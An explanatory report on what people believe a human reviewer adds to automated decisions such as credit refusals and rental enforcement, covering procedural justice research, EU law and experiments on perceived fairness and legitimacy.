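# What people think a human reviewer adds to an automated decision

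## What is human review of an automated decision?

In human review of an automated decision, a person checks a decision about someone that software has made or proposed. Banks use such software to grant or refuse credit, welfare offices to judge claims, employers to sort job applicants, and courts and hospitals to estimate risk. Many of these organisations add a reviewer before the decision takes effect or on appeal. People who hear that a reviewer took part may expect that person to catch mistakes or listen to their side, but what reviewers do can differ from these expectations.

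In a case from Hamburg, a financial company's software rejected credit card applications from several people with good credit, without any human involvement. When the applicants asked for the reasons, the company's answers fell short of its legal duties. Hamburg's data protection commissioner fined it €492,000 for this failure, according to HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025). EU law permits fully automated refusals under narrow conditions, but a company that uses them must be able to tell a decision subject (the person the decision is about) how the software reached its result.

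### Where a person can enter

Suppose the company had employed a credit officer. In an advisory arrangement, the software would score each application and recommend an answer, and the officer would decide every case. In a supervisory arrangement, the software would send out the refusals itself while the officer monitored it and stepped in on some cases. Or the officer could review a refusal after the applicant complains. Any change she makes to what the software decided or proposed is an override. In *Humans in the Loop*, a law review article on how rules assign people to work alongside algorithms, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) make a similar distinction between a human "in the loop", who takes part in the individual decision, and one "on the loop", who oversees the process. Systems "off the loop" run with neither.

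What the officer sees depends on when she enters the process. If the software advises her, she sees every file, but usually with its recommendation, which exposes her to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, considers a process in effect automated when a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it (*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025). If she supervises the software, she sees only a fraction of the files and may never see the unusual ones, since many systems have no way to hand over a case that does not fit. If she hears appeals, she sees only the applicants who complain, which excludes anyone who never learned that software had decided. But an appeal is also the one arrangement in which the applicant's own account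 is almost certain to reach her.

Some oversight does not review individual refusals. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which developers watch performance over many cases and retrain or redesign the system, and from compliance oversight, which enforces regulations and contracts. If an engineer notices that the Hamburg software is refusing too many sound applicants and corrects it, the correction protects later applicants, but the people already refused still need someone to reopen their files.

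### Legitimacy, fairness and procedure

Perceived legitimacy is the extent to which people accept that a decision-maker has the right to decide and that they themselves should obey. Perceived fairness is the narrower judgement that a particular outcome, or the way someone reached it, was just. An applicant can think a bank's refusal was unfair and still accept that the bank had the right to refuse. Researchers still often measure legitimacy through ratings of fairness or willingness to accept the result, so a study of legitimacy may have measured something slightly different. Both concepts describe people's views of a decision or decision-maker, and neither guarantees that the decision was good.

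Psychological research on procedural justice, the fairness of how a decision is reached as distinct from its outcome, ties them together. John Thibaut, a psychologist, and Laurens Walker, a lawyer, reported the founding experiments in *Procedural Justice* (1975). Students took part in simulated disputes that went to trial. Some trials used an adversary procedure, in which each side controlled the presentation of its own evidence, and others used an inquisitorial one, in which the decision-maker ran the inquiry. Participants, including those who lost, rated the adversary procedure fairer. Thibaut and Walker concluded that people will let a third party control the decision if they keep control of the process, meaning the chance to put their case. They attributed this to self-interest, since people expect a more just result when they can put their case.

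In his 1980 essay *What Should Be Done with Equity Theory?*, Gerald Leventhal extended the account from disputes to any allocation of goods. He proposed six rules by which people judge a procedure. It should treat people consistently, keep out the decision-maker's bias, use accurate information, allow mistakes to be corrected, represent the concerns of those it affects, and meet ordinary ethical standards. These rules do not obviously favour a human in the case of the Hamburg applicants. Software that treats similar applications the same way is more consistent than a tired or prejudiced credit officer. The case for a human reviewer is strongest on correcting mistakes and representing applicants' concerns.

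In *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988), Allan Lind and Tom Tyler doubted that self-interest fully explained why people care about procedures. They thought people also treat a procedure as evidence of their standing in the group the authority represents, so courteous and neutral treatment matters to them even when they gain nothing from it. Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested the two explanations against each other in 1990. An experimenter set students a target for a work task. Some students gave their opinion before he set it, some only after he had announced it, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, as self-interest predicts. But those who spoke too late to change the target still rated the procedure fairer than those who gave no opinion.

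That last result suggests that a token review, in which the reviewer lacks the time, information or authority to change the decision, could still make the process seem fairer if the decision subject feels heard.

Tyler extended the argument to legitimacy in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). He surveyed 1,575 Chicago residents and re-interviewed 804 of them a year later. People who thought the police or courts had used fair procedures saw those authorities as more legitimate, and the procedure mattered more than whether they had won or lost. Because this was a survey, some of the link may run the other way, with people who already trusted the police remembering their treatment as fairer, though the second interview let Tyler account for earlier attitudes. All of this research concerned human authorities. Applying it to a choice between software alone and software with a reviewer is an inference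 that a survey or experiment has to test.

### What a reviewer might add

Five beliefs could explain why a decision seems more legitimate when a human reviewer takes part. Each requires something different from the reviewer, and each matches, more or less closely, a role that Crootof and colleagues describe.

| Belief about the reviewer | What would have to be true | Nearest role in Crootof and colleagues |
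|---|---|---|
| Catches errors | Can tell wrong outputs from right ones, and repairs more than they spoil | Corrective (errors, bias) |
| Weighs circumstances | Learns facts that the software lacks, and has permission to use them | Corrective (situational) |
| Shows mercy, or is open to persuasion | Hears the person, and may depart from a rule that the software applied correctly | None of its own |
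| Answers for the outcome | Had real power over the decision, and someone can find and sanction them | Accountability |
| Treats the person with respect | Gives the case genuine attention; on a stronger view, need only be human | Dignitary |

Reducing an automated tool's errors through human review is harder than it looks. In *Human oversight of AI*, an In-Mind article for general readers, Markus Langer, Kevin Baum and Johann Laux imagine a diagnostic tool that is right in 90% of cases and doctors who are right in 80%. Out of 100 diagnoses, the tool gets 10 wrong. A doctor who spots half of those corrects 5, so she reduces the total number of errors only if she overturns fewer than 5 of the 90 correct diagnoses, a false-alarm rate below about 5.6%. In general, a reviewer of a tool with 90% accuracy must be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a right one. At 99% accuracy,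 the reviewer must be more than ninety-nine times as likely.

Poor software makes the reviewer's job easier. Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system called MIDAS that, with no human involved, accused benefit claimants of fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often did not monitor, and then began seizing wages and tax refunds. An audit later found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% where a human reviewer had taken part, as Crootof and colleagues recount. The cases were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so the gap does not cleanly measure what the reviewers added, and a 44% error rate is still bad. Michigan settled a class action by agreeing to involve a human in every fraud determination.

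Weighing circumstances and showing mercy are easy to confuse. A physician weighs circumstances when she discounts a risk score that assumes transfusions are available, because she knows that the patient refuses them on religious grounds and the software did not have that fact. A credit officer shows mercy when he knows only what the software knew, agrees that the applicant fails the rule, and approves the card anyway because the applicant pleaded convincingly. Crootof and colleagues come close to this idea of mercy when they describe situational correction as a kind of equity, a judgement about what ought to happen in place of the general rule, but they classify it under accuracy. The difference matters greatly to the people subject to these decisions, because mercy can help those about whom the software was right.

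The belief that a human reviewer adds accountability is the easiest for organisations to exploit. Crootof and colleagues argue that a reviewer may fairly bear responsibility if she has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. They also describe the "liability sponge", M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang's term for a person who takes the blame for a system she could not control. An applicant who hears that a named officer signed the refusal cannot tell whether the officer was able to make the final decision or is a liability sponge.

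People who think human review shows respect for the person being judged disagree about whether the reviewer must do anything. On the strong version of the dignitary argument, having software make a significant decision about a person reduces that person to a data record, and a human's presence is enough to remedy this, so even a powerless reviewer could satisfy it. The weaker version, which Crootof and colleagues find more palatable, requires the reviewer to show respect by considering context or giving the person a way to contest the result.

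Four conditions appear throughout most of the table. The EDPS takes them from a 2024 paper on effective oversight by Sarah Sterz and colleagues. Under these conditions, the system must give the reviewer a means to intervene, and the reviewer must have the relevant information, the authority to override, and intentions that fit the role. The EDPS also warns that people subject to these decisions, as well as the organisations that deploy the software, may wrongly assume that a human will notice and fix whatever goes wrong.

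Crootof and colleagues list nine roles, more than the table does, because they ask why a policymaker might want a human there. Several of these roles have little to do with the person the decision concerns. A human can be present to slow a process down, to preserve a job, to take over when the machine breaks, to help users operate it, or just to show that something was done about automation. Of the roles that the five beliefs leave out, only the justificatory one would matter to the person affected. It means giving reasons, which requires insight into how the software reached its result but no power to change it. The Hamburg applicants had asked for exactly this. This report counts giving reasons partly under respect and partly under accountability, since people need reasons before they can contest a decision.

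The reasons that Langer, Baum and Laux collect are closer to the decision subject's perspective. They report that people may expect human involvement to prevent bad outcomes, think humans are better at subjective and interpersonal tasks, expect them to show empathy and consider individual circumstances, and find them easier to talk to and perhaps to persuade. A human may also seem to offer an explanation and someone to hold accountable. For these last two reasons, the article cites Crootof, Kaminski and Price, legal scholars reasoning about roles, so the two lists agree partly because one borrows from the other. Finally, a human may make the process feel familiar, as a picture of a credit card does when someone pays by phone. If that familiarity is what raises acceptance, people need not believe anything about the reviewer's work, and a study that measures only the beliefs above would miss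 it.

### What EU law requires

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. This is review on appeal with a right to speak, which is close to what Thibaut and Walker's disputants wanted.

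Whether Article 22 applies depends largely on the word "solely". The Dutch data protection authority's consultation paper *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) interprets it as without meaningful human intervention, so a bank cannot avoid Article 22 just by having an employee click "approve". Under the authority's final guidance of July 2025, human assessors should consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm never received, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. Courts have since had to rule on how much human involvement is enough.

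Article 14 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers "high-risk" AI systems, which include software for judging people's creditworthiness, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. The stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so of the five beliefs, Article 14 mainly concerns the one about catching errors. Langer, Baum and Laux criticise this focus, arguing that the evidence that overseers reduce risk is limited and that it neglects the other things a human might contribute. Article 14 also gives refused applicants no right to meet the overseer or argue their case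 to them.

Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to cover uses such as credit scoring from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A scoring system that a bank already uses by the new date is exempt until its design changes significantly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities, such as those that decide benefit claims, must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

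## What do people say a reviewer adds?

People may want the human intervention that the GDPR promises them for very different reasons. To find out which reasons come to mind, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues interviewed 21 people who rent out their homes to holidaymakers (*Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, 2025). The online interviews took place in July and August 2023 and lasted about an hour each.

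The interviews concerned software that Amsterdam proposed in 2019 to help officials find illegal holiday rentals. Neighbours and rental platforms report suspicious addresses to the city. The software would use records about the owner, the building and past housing cases to estimate how likely a reported home was to be breaking the rules, and officials would then choose which reports to investigate. The city had not deployed the software by January 2024, so the hosts had to imagine dealing with it. But they all rented out homes in cities that already look for illegal rentals, and similar software could one day flag them, rightly or wrongly.

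*Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on the same interviews, describes what the hosts read. They first read an invented news item that introduced the software, then a mock letter with the logo of the host's own city. The letter accused the host of renting illegally, gave a first warning, mentioned a possible penalty of up to €21,750, and allowed six weeks to object by phone. Finally, they read an information sheet that explained the software and listed what had raised the host's score, such as the street code and whether the person who reported the home was anonymous.

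### What the hosts wanted from an official

The hosts mostly welcomed the software. Thirteen of the 21 mentioned its capacity to process data, twelve its efficiency, and nine thought it could find patterns that people miss. Still, 19 judged how capable the process was by whether the software decided alone or with an official. The researchers asked about benefits and drawbacks but not directly about an official's skill or goodwill, so the counts below come from what the hosts brought up themselves.

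| What hosts said | Hosts (of 21) | Closest belief about the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Officials can correct the software's errors | 8 | Catches errors |
| Officials are willing to see the "shades" of a case and complete the software's partial picture | 8 | Weighs circumstances |
| Software cannot take context into account or let people argue their case | 6 | Weighs circumstances, or is open to persuasion |
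| A well-meaning decision-maker needs care, commitment and consideration | 5 | Treats the person with respect |
| Officials should show empathy and politeness | 3 | Treats the person with respect |

One host who wanted an official to check the software's work explained that a house might have an old licence and that databases can be out of date. This error is much easier to fix than the wrong diagnoses in Langer, Baum and Laux's example, because the official only needs a newer record, which the host may be able to send. Few of the hosts wanted people involved earlier, when developers choose the training data or build the software, and only three raised this when they judged how capable the process was.

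The eight hosts who mentioned "shades" expected officials to understand what the software's data left out. Yurrita and colleagues add that the hosts thought a person with the last word kept them from becoming numerical values, which is close to the strong dignitary argument. A single answer can therefore express both a wish for someone to learn the facts of the case and a dislike of being a number, and a reviewer might address one without the other.

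The answers about care and empathy mostly describe what officials should be like. A host who says that officials should be polite and available to explain may not expect the city's officials to be either. The same host might prefer an official to software and still be disappointed. The answer doesn't show that the host believes reviewers are kind.

The hosts hardly mentioned mercy in the interviews. When they imagined getting the letter, they thought that either they had broken the rules or the software had wrongly flagged them. In the first case, they said they would accept the decision if the city showed its justification and evidence. Some admitted they might not have known the rules and would accept a first warning if the city explained it properly. Neither paper's account of these answers includes a host asking an official to overlook a real violation. One host came closer by saying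 that owners might lie but should still have a chance to defend themselves, which is a request to be heard rather than for mercy. Hosts may have been reluctant to tell a researcher that they hoped to talk their way out of a penalty, and a first warning gives them little to plead about.

### What they wanted on appeal

The hosts were generally open to software making the initial decision but insisted on a human if they contested it. Their reasons differed somewhat from those in the table. They thought software could not change the result, while a person could answer questions beyond the standard ones and handle cases the rules define badly. They were partly wrong that software cannot change its result. If a host sends in a missing licence, the city could run the software again with the corrected record and get a different score. But rerunning it would work poorly if the host's objection did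 not fit any field in its data.

They also cared about the reviewer's manner. Many wanted a reviewer who would look for a solution with them, and one contrasted this with a "nameless bureaucrat" who did not really deal with the problem. One wanted to be heard before the city sent any warning. Lind, Kanfer and Earley's experiment also examined when people are heard. The mock letter offered a phone call only after the accusation, and it invited the host to explain "this violation", as if the matter were already settled.

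Many hosts thought that reviewers of algorithmic decisions should be experts in AI, which would be a demanding requirement for a city housing department. Many also wanted a third party, such as a watchdog, to mediate, because the city knows far more than they do about the software and the law. One asked for "someone who is equally informed but who did not build the system". These hosts would not be satisfied with a human reviewer who worked for the department that sent the letter. They care about neutrality, one of the qualities that Tyler and Leventhal thought people look for in a procedure.

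All 21 hosts prioritized learning why the software had flagged them. They wanted to know which rule they had broken and what the evidence was, and a list of factors with scores did not satisfy them. One complained, "Don't give me these numbers." This was the most widespread demand in the interviews, but it is not clearly a demand for a human. Software that checked an address against explicit rules could identify the rule the host had broken, while an official who relied on a probability score might have only the score to offer. Hosts did say that talking to an official would help them understand what they received, especially the technical terms.

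### Who should answer for a mistake

The table doesn't include accountability, but hosts talked about it enough in interviews for Yurrita and colleagues to make it one of their three main themes. As the companion paper describes them, the interviews covered the hosts' background, their views of the software, how they would contest the letter and what information they needed, but had no part specifically about responsibility for errors.

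The hosts agreed that correcting the software's mistakes was not their job. Many mentioned the burden of proving their innocence, and a few wanted compensation for the time they would lose if the software was wrong. One host said that if the city had paid a contractor to build the software, the contractor would have to repair it, but City Hall should take responsibility towards citizens because they would not know about the contractor. Others expected a public body to be more accountable and diligent than a private company, but did not mention a reviewer.

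When the hosts mention individual officials in these answers, they want them to act before the harm occurs. One wanted employees to contest the software's output before sending the letter. Another described a procedure in which the city would contact the owner before issuing a warning, then explain its reasons and discuss them. If the software had made a mistake, the reviewer would also stop it from flagging the same owner again. The reviewer would need power over the software as well as the individual case, which the officials in Amsterdam's plan may not have had.

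The hosts did care about accountability, but they mainly saw the organisation as accountable. Yurrita and colleagues describe no one who wanted a particular official to take the blame. A signature from a "liability sponge" would give these hosts little of what they asked for. The interviews covered only one public service, though, and people might care more about having a named person at a private company, where customers may trust the organisation less.

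### What people choose when they have to trade

In an interview, people can ask for an expert, empathetic and independent reviewer without giving anything up. In a conjoint experiment, participants choose between review procedures that differ in several ways at once, and researchers estimate how much each feature affected the choices. Someone who says a human reviewer is essential may still choose software if it answers much sooner.

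Henrietta Lyons, Senuri Wijenayake and colleagues used this method in *What's the Appeal?* (2022). They varied who reviewed an algorithmic decision, how the review took place and how long it took. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to participate and a quick result. In a survey, participants also rated human review with participation as the fairest kind. They said it offered the best chance of a favourable outcome, let the reviewer fully understand them and their situation, involved a human and preserved their dignity. The hosts' reasons in the table did not include the chance of a better outcome.

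Lyons and colleagues ran another conjoint experiment, published in 2025. Across the two experiments, people favoured a human who decides the case afresh, can be spoken to and costs little. The preference for a fresh decision is the most informative. It suggests that people want more than a human's involvement, since a reviewer who only confirms that the software followed its own rules is also human. People may want to speak to the reviewer to supply missing facts, to plead for leniency or simply to feel taken seriously, and the preference alone doesn't show which.

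People unsurprisingly prefer a cheap review, but that preference conflicts with what interviewees wanted. A reviewer who starts from scratch and talks to every applicant needs time, which someone has to pay for. Yurrita and colleagues acknowledge this problem for public agencies, which may save money by automating the initial decision and then lack the staff to hear objections. They suggest giving reviewers tools such as chatbots to help them handle more cases, as long as people still feel heard. They say agencies that cannot provide a meaningful way to contest decisions might need to stop using the software.

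*A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), a qualitative study in four countries, also found that people wanted flexibility and compassion from a decision-maker and thought algorithmic decisions reduced both. In *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) found that people with a greater desire for control over their lives preferred human review more strongly, and suggested that this desire may be part of the reason people want it.

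### How far to trust the reasons people give

The interview counts are imprecise because there were only 21 hosts. Eight of them (38%) mentioned errors, and three mentioned empathy and politeness. If the hosts had been a random sample, the share of the wider population who would mention errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 59%, and the share who would mention empathy and politeness from about 5% to 35%. These ranges overlap, so the interviews do not show that correcting errors matters to more people than empathy does. A host who never mentioned empathy might also have readily agreed that it matters if the interviewer had asked.

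The hosts were also not a random sample, since Yurrita and colleagues recruited them through online housing channels, posters around their university and personal contacts. They chose equal numbers with low, medium and high knowledge of AI. This is useful for hearing a range of views but makes the counts a poor guide to public opinion. Every host had at least a bachelor's degree and was used to digital platforms. Someone who had lost a welfare payment and had trouble with official letters might care much more about having a person to talk to.

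The materials may have suggested some of the hosts' answers. The news item said that the software supported city employees in their investigations, and the information sheet said that a supervisor made the final decision after a field investigation. The hosts had therefore read about an advisory arrangement before they discussed what officials could contribute. Six hosts also judged the scenario partly by their past dealings with public administration, and four partly by their opinion of the rental policy itself. A host who praised officials' flexibility may have been drawing on a good past experience with an official.

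The researchers also had to interpret the answers, which they sorted into three categories from an established model of trust: ability, benevolence and integrity. Empathy, for example, could count as ability or benevolence, and they chose benevolence. They disclose that they argued in earlier work that people should be able to contest algorithmic decisions. Three researchers took part in the coding, and the team published its codebook so others can check these choices.

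Because the case was hypothetical, the hosts were also more attentive than they might be in real life. A few said they would not have read the information sheet if the interview had not required it, and some raised concerns about the software only after reading it. A person with a real letter might look for the phone number and ignore the rest. But a real threat of a €21,750 penalty might make someone study every line, or care only about getting the decision reversed.

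People may prefer a human reviewer for one reason and give another. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes shoppers who were asked to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked why, none of them mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that position could have affected them. They sincerely gave the kind of reason that usually explains why someone prefers a pair of stockings.

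Familiarity could have a similar hidden effect on preferences about review. Respondents to a consultation on Australia's AI ethics framework called for human review of algorithmic decisions. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, suggested that they might have done so because they distrusted algorithms or were simply used to human review. People who prefer a human because appeals have always worked that way would probably not say so, and might instead say that humans catch mistakes, because that is a sensible thing to want from a reviewer.

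The hosts' reasons may not reliably predict how people react. Twenty of the 21 hosts judged the integrity of the process by the basis for its decisions, and they wanted clear rules and evidence. But in an experiment with 223 people, Yurrita and colleagues found no significant overall difference in perceived integrity between rule-based software and software that calculated probabilities. The experiment may have described the two kinds of software too briefly for people to notice the difference, or the hosts may have cared less about the type of software than about getting a proper explanation.

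Conjoint experiments avoid part of this problem because researchers infer what matters to people from their choices instead of their explanations. But the choices are still hypothetical, and they show which reviewer people prefer, not why. Researchers can test a reason by changing the fact it depends on. If people want a reviewer because she catches errors, they should value her less once they learn that she rarely finds any. If they value her just as much, the reason they gave was probably not the main one.

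## Does adding a reviewer make a decision seem more legitimate?

People who say they want a reviewer may still judge a decision much the same with or without one. To test this, researchers tell some people that software decides alone and others that a person takes part, then ask both groups how fair, acceptable or legitimate the process is. Several large experiments found that including a person improved these ratings. Others found no gain, and researchers described the person's role differently from study to study.

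### Experiments that found a gain

The best evidence of a gain comes from Germany. Kern, Gerdon and colleagues surveyed 3,930 people in July 2021 for *Humans versus machines* (2022), using a panel that recruits its members at random from the general population. Each person read four vignettes, one each about a bank, an employer, a prison and an employment agency.

In the employment agency vignettes, a computer program held data about a jobseeker who might receive a support measure. In the automated version, the program decided. In the advisory version, it gave a recommendation to an employee, who made the final decision. In the third version, the employee compared the jobseeker's data with other people's and decided without a recommendation. Across the four settings, respondents rated the advisory version fairer than the automated one and about as fair as the third.

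Respondents rated full automation worst in the vignettes about jobs and prisons, but they did not rate the versions with a person highly either. Across all the vignettes, they chose "a little fair" or "not at all fair" more often than the two better ratings. Kern and colleagues did not ask them to imagine being the jobseeker or the prisoner, so these are the opinions of onlookers. Ratings of fairness and acceptability had a correlation of 0.91, which suggests that many respondents were making one overall judgment about whether the arrangement was all right.

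The gain was smaller and less regular in the UK. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, ran a conjoint experiment with 2,143 people in December 2019. Participants chose between pairs of systems for processing work visas and residents' parking permits. Software made between 25% and 100% of the decision, depending on the system, and the systems also differed in accuracy, cost and whether applicants could appeal, among other features.

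For visas, people were more likely to choose a system in which a human made 75% of the decision than a fully automated one. The same was true of parking permits when officials had little discretion. A separate group, told that officials had a lot of discretion and granted parking permits according to need and caring responsibilities, preferred a human share of only 25%. All these effects were small compared with those of cost and accuracy. When participants instead rated how fair each system was, a large human share raised the ratings slightly for visas and made no detectable difference for parking.

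Horvath and colleagues also expected human involvement to make up for a system's flaws, including inaccurate software, but it mostly did not. If people valued officials mainly for catching errors, they should want an official involved more when the software is wrong in 20% of cases than when it is wrong in 1%. The experiment showed little sign of this, though the effect of human involvement was small to begin with, so such a difference would be hard to detect.

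The newest large study, *Algorithmic governance* (2025) by Jaakko Hillo, Isak Vento and Tero Erkkilä, also found a gain in legitimacy. It used survey experiments on child protection services in Finland, with 842 top-level public administrators and a representative sample of 3,245 citizens. Both groups saw automated decision-making as more legitimate when a human had discretion over the decision, and also when the algorithm was transparent. The effects were larger among the administrators, contrary to a prediction in *AI in the Public Eye*, an earlier conference paper on the project, that citizens might be more reluctant than civil servants to delegate decisions to an algorithm. Administrators may value this kind of discretion more because they exercise it in their own work.

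Two smaller pieces of evidence support the same conclusion. Naomi Aoki's 2021 online experiment in Japan found that people trusted software for planning nursing care more when assured that humans were still involved in the decisions, though trust is only similar to legitimacy, not the same thing. *Legit or Not?* (Sanchez Velez, 2025), a student thesis at Leiden with only 164 participants, found that people saw automated decisions by Dutch local government as less legitimate without human oversight.

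Nearly all of this research comes from democracies. *Power in the Loop*, an August 2026 conference paper, examines whether a human also adds legitimacy under authoritarian rule. It studies the Health Code system that China used during the COVID-19 pandemic and measures legitimacy by how willing people are to express discontent at a decision.

### Experiments that found none

Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, studied a decision about the participants themselves. In early 2019 they recruited 590 American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and analysed the answers of the 579 who passed an attention check. They told the workers that the site was trying out an algorithm to award its "Masters" qualification, which gives access to better-paid work. They then told each worker, at random, that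 they had passed or failed. Some had read that the algorithm made the final decision, and others that staff then reviewed its decision case by case.

Staff involvement raised perceived fairness by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.13 to 0.31. Failing lowered it by 1.04 points. The results are therefore consistent with a modest gain from human involvement, but not with one nearly as large as the effect of passing or failing. The effect of staff involvement was 0.42 points lower for workers who failed than for those who passed, even though those who failed had something to gain from a second look. This difference was just short of statistical significance.

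The second null result comes from some of the researchers who interviewed the holiday hosts. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) gave 267 online participants a story in which a bank refused Kim a loan for a house or a holiday. Half read that the process was fully automated, and half read that a bank employee oversaw the decision whenever the software's confidence was low. Participants rated the procedure on seven criteria drawn from work by Thibaut and Walker and by Leventhal, such as whether it gave Kim a voice, treated people consistently and allowed for corrections.

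Oversight did not significantly change the average of these ratings (p = 0.95). A high p-value can mean that a study was too weak to detect an effect, so Yurrita and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. It was 7.43, meaning the results were about seven times as likely if oversight had no effect as if it had one, which they call moderate evidence. They had planned the sample size around medium-sized effects, so they could have missed a gain as small as the one in the UK.

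Participants' written comments show that they cared about human involvement. Seventy-five of the 267 asked for more of it, whichever version they had read, and 13 wanted a human to make the final decision in every case. Others saw advantages in the software, with 47 mentioning its speed and 39 expecting it to help remove human bias. In an exploratory analysis, the version with oversight scored slightly lower on consistency and lack of bias. Adding a reviewer may therefore please some people and put off others, leaving the average unchanged.

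### The kind of decision

Some of the disagreement comes from which decisions researchers chose to study. In *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), Christopher Starke and colleagues reviewed the field and found fourteen studies that compared the fairness of human and algorithmic decisions, with ambiguous results. One of the clearer patterns was that perceived fairness depended on the task. In her 2021 experiments, Rosanna Nagtegaal asked public employees about decisions that managers make about staff. According to the review, people rated a combination of human and algorithm as the fairest for highly complex decisions. Starke and colleagues also found evidence that people considered algorithms fairer for simple tasks because they saw humans as subjective and biased.

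The German results fit this pattern fairly well. Kern and colleagues suggest that people may see lending and unemployment services as easier to standardise than hiring or early release from prison, where full automation did worst. They also cite an experiment by Min Kyung Lee (2018), in which people judged human managers fairer than algorithms at hiring and evaluating staff, but no fairer at assigning work and scheduling. If they are right, a reviewer has relatively little to add to a loan refusal, the case that Yurrita and colleagues used.

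The results for British parking permits fit this pattern less well. Judging who needs a space because of caring responsibilities sounds more complex than checking an address, yet people wanted less human involvement in those decisions. They may distinguish between a case that takes skill to judge and one that leaves an official free to favour some applicants over others. Horvath and colleagues varied discretion but not complexity, so their experiment cannot separate their effects.

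### Does the type of arrangement explain the conflict?

Another explanation for the mixed results is that the human had an advisory arrangement with the software in the positive studies but a supervisory one in the null studies. In the German vignettes, an employee decided every case with advice from the software. In the loan story, the software decided and an employee looked at some of its decisions. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that people may think of a decision-maker as either "a human" or "not a human". If so, participants may have put the overseen software in the second category because it still made the first decision. Yurrita and colleagues propose testing advisory arrangements next.

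Further surveys from the United States support this idea. Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, ran nine surveys with more than 4,200 workers on Mechanical Turk, most of whom rated 25 or 30 short vignettes about companies' decisions, from song suggestions to hiring. Participants moved a slider from −100 to 100 to show how far they agreed that a decision was legitimate. In four of the surveys, each vignette ended with a safeguard. In some vignettes, the company had "hired a professional to oversee the automated decision".

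This overseer did no better than a simple notice that a computer had made the decision. It scored 6.49 points lower than the notice in one survey, and the difference was not significant in the other three. These participants rated decisions that humans made alone only slightly higher than decisions by software, with averages of −17.11 and −20.65 in vignettes that varied the same other details.

| Study | Participants | What the person does | Effect of the person |
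|---|---|---|---|
| Kern and colleagues | 3,930 in Germany, July 2021 | Makes the final decision on the software's advice | Fairer and more acceptable |
| Horvath and colleagues | 2,143 in the UK, December 2019 | Makes a stated percentage of the decision | More acceptable in two tasks out of three; little effect on fairness |
| *Algorithmic governance* | 842 administrators and 3,245 citizens in Finland, published 2025 | Has discretion over the decision | More legitimate |
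| Wang and colleagues | 579 in the US, early 2019 | Considers the algorithm's decision case by case | No significant effect on fairness |
| Yurrita and colleagues | 267 online, published 2023 | Oversees decisions when the software is unsure | No effect found on fairness |
| Martin and Waldman | More than 4,200 in the US, published 2022 | Oversees the automated decision | No more legitimate than a notice; less so in one survey |

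The experiment by Wang and colleagues does not fit the explanation, because their staff considered the decisions case by case, whereas a supervisor steps in only on some. It would fit a narrower explanation, that perceived legitimacy depends on whether people learn that a person has the final say. The German vignette stated that the employee made the final decision, but the workers on Mechanical Turk read only that staff considered "the algorithm's decision", and may have doubted that staff would change it.

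Other evidence is harder to reconcile even with the narrower version. Kern and colleagues cite a study of Mechanical Turk workers in which human supervision increased perceived legitimacy. The workers saw automated decisions overseen by a "privacy professional" as more legitimate than either purely algorithmic or purely human ones. The UK experiment is hard to classify, because a human who makes "75% of the decision" could be an adviser, a supervisor or the person who decides.

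The studies also differ in ways unrelated to the arrangement. All three null results come from people who do paid tasks online, while Kern and colleagues and the Finnish researchers surveyed representative samples. The null studies concerned private companies, and most of the positive ones concerned public authorities. Yurrita and colleagues add that their participants each saw only one version of the story and had nothing to compare it with, whereas people in the UK compared two systems side by side. But the lack of a comparison cannot fully explain the null results, because Martin and Waldman's participants saw many vignettes with different safeguards and still did not see decisions with an overseer as more legitimate.

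The type of arrangement is a plausible explanation that fits most of the studies, but none of the six in the table tested it directly. A direct test would have to vary the arrangement while keeping the sample, the decision and the questions the same. *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2023) comes close by varying the degree of human involvement in policing, school admissions and the matching of refugees to places.

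### Appeals and bad outcomes

There is stronger evidence that a right to appeal makes a decision seem fairer than that oversight does. In the loan experiment, Yurrita and colleagues also varied what Kim could do about the refusal. Participants read that Kim could not contest it, that Kim could object and send more information to the same system, or that Kim could ask a different human to make a new decision from the original information. Both kinds of appeal made the procedure seem clearly fairer than no appeal, and the right to contest accounted for about 14% of the variation in the ratings that the other factors left unexplained.

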